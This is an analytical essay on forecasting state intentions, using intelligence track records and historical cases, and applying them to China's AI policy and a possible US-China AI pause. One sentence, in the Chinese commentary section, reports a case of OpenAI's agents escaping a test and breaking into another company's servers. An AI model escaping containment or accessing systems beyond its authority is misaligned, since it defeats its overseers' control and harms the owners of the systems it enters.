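Gartzke says that A should offer just enough to satisfy the average B, which is $30 here, and that war and peace are then equally likely. In this version, A does better by offering $40. That offer is worth $52.50 to A on average, compared with $50 for an offer of $30, because A is less likely to have to pay for a war. B will reject $40 only if war would cost it less than $10, so the chance of war is 25%.

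If state A learned more about state B, it would adjust its offer accordingly, so whatever still causes a war must be something A didn't know. Gartzke compares A to an archer who allows for everything they know about the bow and the wind but still misses slightly for reasons peculiar to each shot. He thinks scholars may be able to predict which states will have a crisis, but will do little better than chance at predicting which crises will become wars.

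A doesn't know what B will do, but it knows how B's possible costs are distributed, so it can put a number on B's resolve, 25%. In Knight's terms, A faces risk rather than uncertainty.

Gartzke gets this result by assuming that rational states have beliefs that are right on average. He suggests that archers and leaders might learn to aim well through trial and error, or that the bad ones might get fewer chances. That is plausible for border disputes, which states have had many times, but less so for an agreement to pause work on superintelligence, which nobody has tried. If A had no idea how B's costs were distributed, it would have no basis for the 25% figure.

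### Being unsure without being clueless

Rosato makes much firmer predictions about the United States and China than his view of intentions might suggest. He writes that the two are "destined" to compete intensely if China completes its rise, and that little either side says or does will persuade the other that it will always be peaceful. In *On the United States and China*, he argues that the United States was already competing between 2000 and 2020 because it was acutely uncertain about China's intentions, and he expects war to become more likely if China keeps rising.

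This is a confident forecast of how two governments will behave, made by someone who thinks governments' plans are almost impossible to discover. He can defend it by saying that mistrust pushes every great power to compete, whatever it intends. But if that is true, an analyst can predict a good deal about a rival without knowing its intentions.

"Never confident" might mean that a government can never justify a *high* probability that its rival is benign, or that it can't justify *any* probability. Most of Rosato's argument supports only the first reading. He says that great powers have rarely shown much restraint, that they have often broken their promises about force, and that democracies are no more peaceful than other states. These are all claims about how often things happen, and a government could use such frequencies to start forming a prior. If the clues really are uninformative,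 a Bayesian who starts with a 60% probability that the rival is benign will stay at 60%, and so will still have a probability without being confident.

His point about deception instead casts doubt on the likelihood ratio. A government that doesn't know how often hostile states fake a signal may end up with a range of probabilities that more signals won't narrow.

A middling probability may be enough to act on. In the first example of offering China a mutual pause, America would gain 3 if the pause succeeded and lose 1 if China cheated, so the offer was worth making if the chance that China would keep the pause was above 25%. If America would lose 57 from cheating, the chance would have to be above 95%. Rosato's argument that uncertainty leads to constant competition requires losses about that large relative to the gains. Such losses are easy to imagine if the danger is a surprise attack,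 but Scobell and He warn that a government that always plans for the worst may bring it about. With an AI pause, the loss from cheating depends partly on how far ahead a cheater could get before inspectors noticed, which engineers can study without knowing China's intentions.

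## How accurate past estimates of intentions have been

Rosato's case against reading intentions comes mostly from diplomatic history, where scholars still argue about who believed what. Forecasts scored against events are a cleaner test. If people can estimate what foreign governments will do, those who do so professionally should beat chance.

Most intelligence services don't track their own forecasts and so don't know how accurate they are, according to *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021). One exception is a Canadian government unit whose analysts gave numerical probabilities for their forecasts in internal versions of their reports. *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) studied 1,514 of these forecasts, made between 2005 and 2011 by 15 analysts covering the Middle East and Africa. Some were directly about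 intentions. For example, one analyst gave a 1 in 10 chance that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war within six months. Outside experts then determined what had happened.

Researchers usually grade such forecasts with the *Brier score*, the square of the gap between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, and always forecasting 50% scores 0.25. The Canadian analysts averaged 0.074, and about 94% of their forecasts were on the right side of 50%. They were also too cautious. When Mandel and Barnes changed every 75% to 90%, every 90% to 100%, and adjusted the other forecasts similarly, the typical gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies fell from 12.7 percentage points to 4.6.

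That is an excellent record, but it may partly reflect easy questions. Tetlock and Mellers (2014), in *Judging political judgment*, note that more than half of the forecasts scored 0 or 0.01, meaning the analysts were nearly certain and right. Forecasting the weather is easier in Phoenix, where it seldom changes, than in St. Louis. They also note that an analyst who was wrong only once, but missed World War III, should not expect praise. Suppose a country starts a war in one year out of a hundred. An analyst who says 0% every year will average 0.01, which is a better score than the 0.018 of an analyst who says 10% every year.

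Mandel and Barnes later looked at a larger set of reports in *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* and found no support for the idea that analysts did well because their topics were easy. The analysts did as well on the key judgments at the front of their reports as on the rest. This is some evidence against that idea, though important judgments are not necessarily hard to make.

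### How much a precise number adds

From 2011, the American government's intelligence research agency, IARPA, sponsored a larger test, a series of tournaments in which volunteers forecast world events, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a certain date. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2017) analysed 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 people made on 380 of the tournament questions. The organisers called the top 2% each year "superforecasters", and most of them stayed ahead of the others in later years, which luck alone would not explain.

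Friedman and colleagues tested whether the detail in these numbers was meaningful by rounding each forecast to the middle of a wider band and scoring it again. The average score got 31% worse with two bands (roughly "likely" and "unlikely"), 12% worse with three, and less than 1% worse with the seven phrases that American intelligence agencies recommend, from "remote" to "almost certain". Superforecasters' scores worsened more, by about 6% with the seven phrases and more than 500% with two bands.

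So forecasters can be more precise than "probably" about foreign governments, at least on questions like these, contrary to what sceptics think. But seven bands are almost enough for most forecasters, and an analyst who says "between 30 and 45%" instead of 37% loses very little accuracy. Rounding replaces one number with another, though, so Friedman and colleagues did not compare giving a number with declining to give one, which limits what their test shows against the sceptics.

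### What officials believe off the cuff

Officials do much worse when they answer quickly. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) surveyed 1,894 military officers and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners, nearly all of them students at four defence colleges. They gave 63,130 estimates, mostly of whether statements about current affairs were true, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. A smaller number were forecasts.

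When the officials said something was 90% likely to be true, it was true 57% of the time. When they were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. They were even more overconfident on the forecasts than on the facts.

| Who | What they estimated | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Canadian intelligence analysts | Events in the Middle East and Africa, nearly all within a year | 0.074 |
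| Tournament superforecasters | World events, usually a few months away | 0.093 |
| All tournament forecasters | The same | 0.153 |
| Somebody who always says 50% | Anything | 0.250 |
| NATO-country officials | Mostly current facts, in a quick survey | 0.280 |

The questions differ in difficulty, so the table can't rank the groups exactly. Still, about two thirds of the officials would have done better by answering 50% to every question. The statements they thought more likely were true more often, so they did know something, but their overconfidence cancelled it out.

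Friedman gave some participants, chosen at random, a short text explaining that earlier participants had been too sure of themselves. They read it for about two minutes and then averaged 0.274, against 0.291 for the others (lower is better). That is a good improvement for so little training, but the trained group still did worse than somebody who always says 50%. Almost all of the improvement came from lower confidence, which is useful but doesn't add to anyone's knowledge of the world.

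Friedman also found that people tend to overestimate the chance of whatever they are asked about. He asked half of one group how likely it was that the jihadist group Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and the other half how likely the reverse was. Across 280 questions of this kind, the two average answers added up to 110% rather than 100%. An official asked only "how likely is China to keep racing if we pause?" may therefore give a higher figure than the same official would imply if asked how likely China was to stop. Asking both questions is an easy way to check for this.

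The Canadian analysts were underconfident and these officials far too confident, probably largely because they gave their judgments in different settings. The analysts wrote reports that their managers reviewed and that they might have to defend, while the officials were answering a survey. A minister's claim at a conference that a rival "won't" do something is more like a survey answer than a reviewed report, so listeners should discount it. Nobody knows whether Chinese officials make the same mistakes about America, because Friedman could study only countries that send students to these colleges.

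### Missiles in Cuba

Average scores don't show the individual cases that people remember. *The Military Buildup in Cuba*, a CIA estimate dated 19 September 1962, concluded that Moscow was shipping arms to Cuba mainly to protect Fidel Castro's government from an American attack. The analysts considered whether Moscow might also install medium-range nuclear missiles, but they thought a submarine base was more likely and that either would be incompatible with Soviet behavior up to then. On 14 October a spy plane photographed the missile sites.

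By September the plan was a secret rather than a mystery. In a memorandum that November, *CIA Handling of the Soviet Build-up in Cuba*, Lehman (1962) reasoned that Moscow must have decided by the spring to turn the island into a military base. The analysts had no evidence of the missiles. Sherman Kent, who ran the board responsible for the estimate, defended it in *A Crucial Estimate Relived* (Kent, 1964). He recalls that the CIA's inspector general later found eight reports, among more than a thousand pieces of information, that could have pointed to the missiles. Kent thought that two or three of them should have raised the alarm, and none had arrived by 19 September.

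Without direct evidence, the analysts treated the secret as if it were a mystery. They used precedent to judge what Soviet leaders would probably do. They reasoned that these leaders had been cautious in earlier crises and surely knew how angry Americans were about Castro, so they wouldn't take such a risk. Kent admitted that his colleagues missed the decision because they couldn't believe that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would make such a mistake.

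Smith (2007), in *The Perils of Analysis*, thinks the analysts had assumed Khrushchev would reason like a Western decision maker. They were right that he feared an American invasion. But he calculated that America would not dare to attack once the missiles were ready to fire. The analysts got his plan wrong even though they understood his goal, which is an easy mistake when several plans would serve the same goal.

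Moscow also faced a real mystery in how President Kennedy would react. According to the CIA's *The Soviet Missile Base Venture in Cuba* (1964), Khrushchev changed his mind about the probable American response while his forces were still deploying the missiles. So a perfect spy in the Kremlin that summer could have reported the plan, but not whether Khrushchev would stick to it under pressure.

The CIA's director, John McCone, predicted in August 1962 that the Soviets would put missiles in Cuba. We can't tell from one correct forecast whether he understood Khrushchev better than the analysts who thought it unlikely, or was just more suspicious. The analysts' mistake is also hard to judge, because they gave no probability. If they would have put the chance of missiles at 10%, we should expect them to be surprised about once in ten such estimates.

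Kent also explained why they hadn't just warned of the worst. An analyst who reports every terrible thing a rival could do will never look careless, but readers will either stop listening or become frightened and choose a bad policy. The same objection applies to using maximin on a rival's intentions.

### Iran's halted programme

In 2005 American intelligence agencies judged with high confidence that Iran was determined to develop nuclear weapons. In December 2007 they published the main findings of a new estimate, *Iran: Nuclear Intentions and Capabilities*. They now judged with high confidence that Iran had halted its weapons programme in autumn 2003, and with moderate confidence that it had not restarted it by mid-2007. By "weapons programme" they meant weapon design and secret work on nuclear material, not Iran's open uranium enrichment.

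The halt was a secret, in that people in Tehran knew about it. The agencies seem to have got it right, though about four years late. In 2015 the International Atomic Energy Agency concluded that Iran had run a co-ordinated effort to develop a bomb before the end of 2003, and that only some activities continued afterwards. The judgments of 2005 and 2007 may both be correct, because a government can pause a project that it still wants to finish.

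What Iran would do next was a mystery, and the agencies were much more careful about it. They wrote that they didn't know whether Iran currently intended to develop nuclear weapons, but that it was at least keeping the option open. They thought some mixture of pressure and incentives might persuade its leaders to extend the halt. That forecast depended on which policy was adopted, and it was so hedged that almost nothing Iran did could have proved it wrong.

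Friedman recounts that Nicholas Miller examined 199 judgments about nuclear proliferation in American national estimates and found that they were very overconfident at first but improved over time. Nuclear weapons programmes leave traces, and analysts have now watched enough countries start one to have similar cases to compare, but they have no such cases for an AI pause.

### The end of the Cold War

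American analysts knew for years that the Soviet economy was in trouble, but few expected Moscow to give up control of its Eastern European allies in 1989. Even fewer expected the Soviet Union to dissolve two years later.

The unforeseen collapse of the Soviet bloc was a mystery, in that no spy could have stolen the plan for it because nobody in charge had one. Mikhail Gorbachev wanted to reform the Soviet system, not to end it. The Berlin Wall opened on 9 November 1989 after an East German spokesman mistakenly told reporters that new travel rules took effect at once. The hardliners who tried to seize power in Moscow in August 1991 meant to save the union but hastened its collapse.

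Some of it could still have been estimated. Gorbachev's policy on whether to send tanks if a communist government needed rescuing was conditional, and he gave evidence about it in December 1988, when he announced that he would unilaterally cut Soviet forces by half a million troops. If an analyst had put the chance that he would refrain from using force at 10%, and thought such an announcement was four times as likely from a leader who would refrain as from one who would not, she should have raised her estimate to about 31%. That would have been a useful warning, even though she could not have foreseen the spokesman's mistake.

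### The invasion of Ukraine

The warning about Russia's invasion of Ukraine was one of American intelligence's most public successes. From late 2021, as Russian troops gathered near the border, American officials said that Russia was preparing a large attack. Ukraine's government played down the danger and did not mobilise. When Russia invaded on the morning of 24 February 2022, the brigade that was supposed to defend Kyiv was still leaving its barracks. Only about 200 national guard soldiers held Hostomel airport, which the Americans had named as a likely target.

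The United States uncovered much of Russia's secret plan to invade Ukraine, but found it harder to tell whether Vladimir Putin had made the final decision to go ahead. American officials said for months that they didn't know, and President Biden first said on 18 February 2022 that he was convinced Putin had decided.

Ukrainian analysts could see the same troops, but they relied on precedent, as the Americans had over Cuba. Since 2014 Russia had mostly used limited force, sabotage and disinformation against Ukraine, so the analysts expected a coup attempt or an offensive in the east. They had also decided which military moves would signal a full invasion, and Russia never made those moves.

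It is hard to tell how likely Ukraine's leaders thought an invasion was. At least one senior intelligence official refused to believe it would happen until hours before it began. But President Volodymyr Zelensky later said open warnings would have cost the country $7 billion a month, and mobilising might have caused the unrest he feared Russia was trying to create. A government in that position could put the chance of invasion at 30% and still tell everyone to stay calm.

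American agencies had read Russia's hidden plan correctly, but American officials then badly misjudged how Ukrainians would respond to it. The most senior American general predicted that Kyiv might fall within about 72 hours. How hard Ukrainians would fight was a mystery, because it depended on what millions of people, including their president, would do in a situation they had never faced. Predicting how China would respond to an American pause is much more like predicting Ukraine's resistance than like uncovering Russia's plan.

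We can't judge from four famous cases how often such estimates succeed, since people mostly remember the surprises. But the cases suggest that analysts can estimate secrets accurately when they have sources, and that precedent is a poor substitute for sources when a leader is about to break with it.

### Machines that forecast

AI systems have recently become about as good at forecasting as skilled people. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots on the forecasting site Metaculus. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, which chance could easily explain, down from about 20 points in the spring of 2025. The best individual people are still ahead, since professionals took the top four places on the combined leaderboard. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that the Forecasting Research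 Institute also announced in July that AI agents had probably drawn level with skilled human forecasters on its own benchmark.

Those scores pool questions on many subjects, so they don't show how well people or machines forecast Chinese or American AI policy. Some evidence suggests that forecasting it a few months ahead isn't unusually hard. Friedman and colleagues sorted the questions in the IARPA tournaments into eleven regions and fifteen topics, and found that a question's region and topic did little to predict how finely people could distinguish probabilities.

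Forecasting bots can answer thousands of questions and update the answers every day. A government could ask one how Beijing would react to each of fifty versions of an American offer, which is more than a panel of experts would be willing to answer. But a bot's good record on questions that resolve within a few months is no better evidence that those fifty estimates are accurate than a person's record would be. The bot also wouldn't have the ministry's secret paper unless someone had stolen it.

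### Forecasts about machines

Estimates of what a rival will do about AI also depend on what AI will be able to do, which people have forecast badly. Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened.

| Forecast | Expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test (Todd's own forecast) | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
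| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time (most forecasters) | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic (superforecasters) | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026, by Todd's count |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics (median of over 1,000 researchers, December 2024) | About 2054 | Apparently in September 2026, though full validation could take years |

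Superforecasters and the general public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, while the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it. The superforecasters' errors are a problem for anyone who wants to rely on them here, because they had earned their reputation on geopolitics. Their skill at forecasting elections and ceasefires evidently did not carry over to a technology whose progress had recently sped up. Todd made some of the same mistakes. He says that in early 2025 he didn't know whether the faster trend would last, so he often chose a forecast between the old trend and the new one.

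These errors can ruin an otherwise sound judgment about a government. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 60% chance that Beijing will put strict limits on AI by 2028 if machines can do most AI research by then, and a 5% chance if they can't. If she puts the chance of machines reaching that level at 10%, her overall estimate for strict limits will be 10.5%. If the right figure for the machines was 70%, her estimate should have been 43.5%, so she would be off by a factor of about four even if she understood the Politburo perfectly.

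Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on employment or GDP by now. People may be better at predicting how slowly institutions react than how quickly AI improves, which is mildly encouraging for anyone trying to predict a government.

### From next month to the next decade

The good records come from clear questions about the near future. About 96% of the Canadian forecasts concerned events less than a year away, and the average tournament forecast came 76 days before its question closed. Mandel and Barnes found no significant difference in accuracy between forecasts for the next six months and those for the six months after that, but it would be rash to assume the same over a decade. Tetlock's earlier study of political experts included many forecasts for five years ahead or more. Its best forecasters explained about 20% of the variation in outcomes,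 which is better than chance but well below the Canadian analysts' 76%. The longer time horizon may explain only part of the gap, since the experts answered anonymously and so had less reason to be careful.

Mandel and Barnes also could not determine the outcome of about a fifth of the numerical forecasts they collected, usually because the wording was too vague. "Will China slow down?" would probably have the same problem unless it specified which companies, which models and how much slower.

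The largest gap in the evidence concerns conditional forecasts, which predict what a government would do if something else happened. These forecasts matter most for an AI pause. About 15% of the judgments in the Canadian reports were conditional, but the analysts put no numbers on them, so Mandel and Barnes left them out of their study, the best one on intelligence forecasting. Even with numbers, they would be hard to score. If America never pauses, nobody will find out what China would have done, so there will be no way to tell whether a forecast of 5% was better than one of 95%.

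Forecasters sensibly reply that the distant question can be broken into nearer ones. Someone who wants to know whether Beijing would keep to a pause in 2032 could ask whether it will open a channel for AI incident alerts by next June, and whether it will let foreign experts into a data centre by the end of 2028. These questions have clear answers, and the answers show which forecasters deserve attention and provide evidence about the distant question.

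This helps only to the extent that people agree on how the near questions bear on the distant one. Suppose two analysts both think that the alert channel has a 70% chance of opening, and that Beijing would be 20% likely to keep a pause if it never did. If the channel did open, one would put the chance of Beijing keeping the pause at 40% and the other at 60%. Their overall estimates are therefore 34% and 48%. If the channel then opens, their estimates become 40% and 60%. They now disagree more than before, even though they forecast the near question equally well.

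Breaking up a question can also compound small errors. If a lasting pause requires three steps, and each has a 70% chance of happening if the earlier ones do, the chance of all three is about 34%. A forecaster who overestimates each step by ten percentage points will arrive at about 51%.

The two analysts could try to settle whether 40% or 60% is right by counting how often states that set up hotlines later kept their arms control agreements. But they would have to decide which cases are similar enough to count, which is Knight's problem again, and no tournament has scored anyone on that choice.

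## What the evidence shows about China's intentions

Chinese leaders have published a great deal about what they want from AI, but much less about what they would do if America stopped developing it. Outside observers have to infer that from official plans and from what Chinese companies say and build. The evidence supports a fairly confident account of what Beijing is doing now, but people disagree about how much it reveals about what Beijing believes or would do if circumstances changed.

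### A steady line on adoption

China's official plans for AI have been consistent for nine years, which is the best reason to think its intentions can be inferred. In 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, set the goal of making the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The "AI+" policy of August 2025 set a target for new kinds of smart devices and AI agents to reach a penetration rate above 70% by 2027 and above 90% by 2030. The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 promised to deepen and extend AI+.

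Yang Jianlei 杨建磊 (2026) explains the thinking behind the plan in *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* ("The stronger AI gets, what do we need more?"), an article in a magazine for Party theorists. Yang considers AI a tool of production rather than a second kind of mind. He warns that the country could make strategic mistakes if people panic about machines replacing humans or believe that algorithms can solve everything. He thinks China's strengths are cheap and plentiful electricity, a complete industrial base and millions of factories where it can try things out.

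Western analysts have reached similar conclusions by looking at what Chinese companies do. Kyle Chan argues in Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* that these companies compete mainly on efficiency, adoption and putting AI into physical products, and talk less than American ones about AGI as a turning point in history. They give away most of their leading models to attract users. Several have already launched phones whose AI assistants can operate apps, and robotics firms are racing to produce humanoid robots by the thousand. America's four largest cloud companies, meanwhile, have announced $650 billion of AI spending for this year. The Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh had also argued in 2025 that there was little evidence of a Chinese race to AGI.

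*Shooting the Suns* (Bequelin, 2026) places China's approach to AI in a long history of treating science as a main means of development and state-building. If Bequelin is right, the AI+ policy reflects a long-standing disposition that will probably outlast the officials who drafted the policy.

An analyst who had read all this could predict quite well that the next official plan would cover factories, hospitals and government services, with some mention of safety. But the documents are weak evidence against a hidden plan to build AGI, because a leadership with such a plan would also want robots in its factories and would publish much the same documents. Suppose the chance of seeing these documents is 95% if there is no hidden plan and 80% if there is one. The likelihood ratio is then about 0.84, so seeing them would lower a 20% estimate of the chance of a hidden plan to about 17%.

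Chan also says that Chinese companies focus on efficiency partly because they have fewer advanced chips and less money than their American rivals. They may focus on it less if those shortages end.

### What the laboratories want

The heads of several Chinese AI companies talk about AGI. An anonymous writer for the newsletter ChinaTalk collected some of their statements in early 2025. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek said "Our destination is AGI", and Yang Zhilin of Moonshot called it the only thing worth doing in the next ten years. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, argued that because wages make up half of the world's GDP, a company that achieved AGI would create the world's largest industry. Robin Li of Baidu, however, said that the best AI was still far from AGI and that nobody knew how to get there.

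By late 2026, some Chinese AI companies were also talking about recursive self-improvement. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls self-improvement "a very plain idea". Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, a think tank, told Thompson that he takes such talk more seriously than most people do. He thinks Chinese laboratories see themselves as fast followers, expecting American companies to solve the hard problems of alignment and security and planning to use the results.

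However, Chinese and American researchers may mean different things by "AGI". Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab finds that Chinese researchers tend to imagine human-level AI arriving slowly, through robots that learn from the physical world, while Americans are more likely to imagine software that rapidly improves itself. Qian suspects that each side imagines the kind of AI it is best equipped to build, since China has the robot factories and America has the chips. A Chinese founder could therefore be sincerely committed to AGI and still see no reason to rush to build the kind of AI that worries American strategists.

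Some of the people building China's models are in the race reluctantly. Zhang (2026), in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, translates a blog post by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek engineer who expects AI to match his own work within a year. Liu writes that other companies' models would end his career even if he slacked off, so he has no choice but to join the "cruel arms race", and that he doesn't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to share the best AI with everyone. His preferences are roughly those of an assurance game. Liu is one engineer and has no say in what China does, but his post shows that someone can work hard at a Chinese laboratory without wanting the race.

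The laboratories' ambitions matter less if the government can overrule them, and it often has. Baidu showed its chatbot ERNIE in March 2023 but had to wait months for regulators to finish their rules and license its public release. Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, was once a favourite of the premier, but his company later suffered in a crackdown on technology firms. Puel (2026) argues in *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA* that China's pursuit of AI is inseparable from the Party's need to stay in control.

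### One body of evidence, two readings

The ChinaTalk article stages a debate on whether China is racing to AGI, between a Believer who thinks it is and a Skeptic who doubts it. They agree on nearly all the facts. In the spring of 2023, the Politburo, the Party's top decision-making body, called for the development of 通用人工智能. The Believer translates this as "artificial general intelligence" and reads it as a national ambition. The Skeptic points out that it can also mean "general-purpose AI", such as a chatbot that can do many tasks, and that ChatGPT had come out only months before.

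They also agree that in early 2025 nobody in China was building clusters of 100,000 chips like the American ones. The Skeptic concludes that no one with money believed AGI was close. The Believer blames American export controls and says Chinese companies would build such clusters if they had the chips.

Likelihood ratios show how far apart these readings are. The claim is that China's top leaders expect AGI within a few years and are racing to build it first. The percentages below are invented, but they fit what the two characters say.

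| Evidence | Believer | Skeptic |
|---|---|---|
| The Politburo uses the phrase | 60% likely if racing, 15% if not: ratio 4 | 60% if racing, 50% if not: ratio 1.2 |
| Nobody builds very large clusters | 80% if racing, 90% if not: ratio about 0.9 | 10% if racing, 80% if not: ratio about 0.13 |
| Probability of racing, starting from 20% | About 47% | About 4% |

Two people who start with the same prior and see the same facts can therefore end up more than 40 points apart.

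They could narrow the gap with facts about what the evidence means. A couple of months after the Politburo meeting, the Party's newspaper, the People's Daily, ran an article explaining the phrase. The article contrasted it with "specialised AI" and described AI that can do many kinds of task, not AI that can outthink people. The Skeptic adds that the Party usually clarifies big announcements through such follow-up articles. Chinese also has a separate term for superintelligence, 超级人工智能, which an official who meant superintelligence could use. Peng Fei 彭飞 and Zeng Yi 曾毅 (2026) distinguish between the two terms in the same newspaper, in *为何全球关注超级人工智能* ("Why the world is paying attention to superintelligence").

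The industry ministry's response to the Politburo's call also supports the Skeptic. The ministry listed 通用人工智能 as a funding priority alongside the metaverse, humanoid robots and brain-computer interfaces, and described projects whose data centres would have just 1,024 chips.

The Skeptic cites an estimate that China added more than a million AI chips in 2024, enough for several of the largest clusters, but scattered them among many small sites. This weakens the Believer's excuse but doesn't fully remove it, because the chips belonged to different companies and local governments, and putting them all in one building would have taken a political decision as well as money.

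A better test is a case, described by Chan, where Beijing could have had more chips and chose not to. After Washington relaxed its controls on a powerful Nvidia chip, the H200, Beijing limited imports to protect its own chip industry. Leaders who expected AGI within a few years would have had a strong reason to take every chip they could get. If 20% of such leaders would have limited imports, compared with 60% of leaders who were not racing, the likelihood ratio is one third. The Believer's estimate would then fall from 47% to about 23%, and the Skeptic's from 4% to about 1%.

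The Believer could reply that Washington might cut off the supply again, so a government preparing for a long contest would build its own chip industry first. That is a good reply, but the Believer would have to give up the claim that Chinese leaders think AGI is only a few years away.

The Believer and the Skeptic disagree about funding in the same way. In January 2025 the Bank of China promised 1 trillion yuan, about $140 billion, for AI over five years. The Believer sees this as strong evidence of commitment. The Skeptic notes that it comes to about $28 billion a year, which also has to cover robots, drones, biomanufacturing and new materials.

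The ChinaTalk writer concludes that the Skeptic wins the debate, especially on government policy. That conclusion was fair on the evidence of early 2025, but it concerns only China's plan at the time and the beliefs behind it. Neither character discusses what China would do if America paused.

### The Qiushi warning

On 16 November 2026 the Party's theory journal, Qiushi, published a warning about an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly makes itself more capable and could then develop goals at odds with what people expect and threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. Some Chinese readers understand the term, 智能爆发, more loosely as "intelligence burst".

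The warning would matter a great deal if it reflected the leadership's view, because leaders who fear losing control of AI are more likely to prefer a mutual pause to a race. But Qiushi publishes essays by scholars and officials as well as speeches by Xi Jinping, so an article can be approved for publication there without being policy. The article also doesn't call for anyone to slow down.

In July 2026, Xi said that AI should be like a fine horse that runs both fast and steadily. Qiushi Online's commentary on the speech, *让人工智能这匹千里马既跑得快又跑得稳* (2026), added that stability without speed is stagnation, and speed without stability is reckless. A pause on AI development is hard to reconcile with the first of these claims.

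Five days later, on the same website, Zhong Yan 钟言 (2026) published *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who takes the blame if AI gets out of control?"), which discussed a case in which OpenAI's agents had escaped a test and broken into another company's servers. Zhong treated loss of control as a real danger and cited the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20% chance of losing control completely. He concluded that the answer was to speed up the governance of AI, and certainly not to refuse to develop it. He also blamed the American system for paying too little attention to safety.

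Other official statements that autumn addressed different dangers. In September the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an essay on six risks from AI. Rao (2026) reports in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* that one was a threat to the security of the political regime. The columnist Catherine Thorbecke wrote in The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) that Beijing's more immediate fear was people using AI to tear society apart. But The Straits Times reported in *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) that Chinese policymakers had been preparing for some of the dangers that worry Anthropic's researchers.

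Newspaper writers could be more dismissive. Yu Yongjie 于永杰 (2026) wrote in the Beijing Youth Daily article *最该被恐惧的，是手握“致命武器”的人* ("The people to fear most are those holding the deadly weapon") that no technology had ever caused doomsday. Yu thought Westerners feared AI because nobody could restrain the companies that own it, whereas in China the state would correct any force that harmed society. He conceded that the fear might not be groundless.

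The Qiushi article appeared eight weeks after Yu's. Two weeks after that, the journal's website reprinted the People's Daily article *加快构建安全可控的人工智能发展体系* ("Build a safe and controllable system for AI development faster") by Zhang Hongshi 张洪石 (2026), the head of a provincial academy of social sciences. Zhang quoted Xi's July speech on keeping AI under human control and asked for monitoring, audits, emergency drills and stricter checks on high-risk systems. He listed loss of control among the dangers but wrote nothing about human survival or slowing down.

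Suppose an analyst had put a 20% chance on China's top leaders regarding loss of control as a threat to survival that should shape policy. If leaders with that view were 50% likely to let Qiushi print the warning, and other leaders were 20% likely to, she should raise her estimate to about 38%. If Zhang's article was 60% likely to leave out human survival under leaders who were worried about it, and 90% likely to under leaders who weren't, she should then lower her estimate to about 29%.

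The warning is evidence that the leadership tolerates this fear and may share it, but it is not a policy announcement. Articles repeating the language under a senior official's name would be much stronger evidence.

### The four test questions

For China, the answers to the four test questions range from ones we can estimate fairly well to ones we can hardly estimate at all. The figures below are judgements, not calculations.

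| Question | Is there an estimable answer? | Rough answer |
|---|---|---|
| Will Beijing finish a two-gigawatt state-run cluster by the end of 2028? | Yes | About 10% |
| Do its top leaders expect AGI within five years? | Only as a range | 5 to 40% |
| Would it keep to a pause if it suspected America of cheating? | Only as a very wide range, which depends on American acts | 10 to 60% |
| What would it do with a decisive lead? | No | Some uses look more likely than others |

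The main obstacle to the cluster is chips. If each chip needs about 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, two gigawatts would run about 1.3 million of them. That is more than the million or so that China added in 2024, according to the estimate in the ChinaTalk debate. Electricity is much less of a problem, if Yang is right about China's power grid. A forecaster would also have to decide whether a cluster built by state-owned China Mobile counts, and whether several linked sites count as one cluster. A generous definition might double the estimate, but two forecasters who agreed on the definition should reach fairly similar estimates.

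The range for Chinese leaders' expectations is about as wide as the gap between the Believer and the Skeptic, with some allowance for later events.

The official record contains little evidence about whether China would keep to a pause. Rao reports that in September Beijing rejected American calls to slow AI development, but those calls came with no offer of a treaty or inspections, so Beijing would have been about as likely to reject them whether or not it would keep to a pause. The Party wants to control AI, so it might like limits on the technology, but its suspicion of Washington is a reason to think it would leave an agreement early. It is unclear how to weigh these considerations.

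Chinese officials describe AI as a global public good and have promised 5,000 training places for people from developing countries. This reveals almost nothing about what they would do with a decisive lead, since any government would say something similar. Sheehan doubts that superintelligence would give China such a lead, because the nuclear specialists he has talked to find it hard to believe that AI could disarm a nuclear power. An analyst can still make the kind of comparison Keynes allowed. The Party would probably use a lead to secure its rule at home before it tried anything as risky as disarming the United States. But that comparison doesn't cover options nobody has thought of.

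### Did Beijing change, or did the experts?

Expert opinion about China and AGI shifted somewhat between 2025 and late 2026. In early 2025, the ChinaTalk writer saw no clear evidence that senior policymakers expected AGI soon. Thompson wrote in September 2026 that certainty on this point was weakening. By November, jacquesthibs had the impression that Chinese companies believed in AGI but not yet in superintelligence. But Chorzempa still called himself an outlier, so most specialists evidently didn't share his view.

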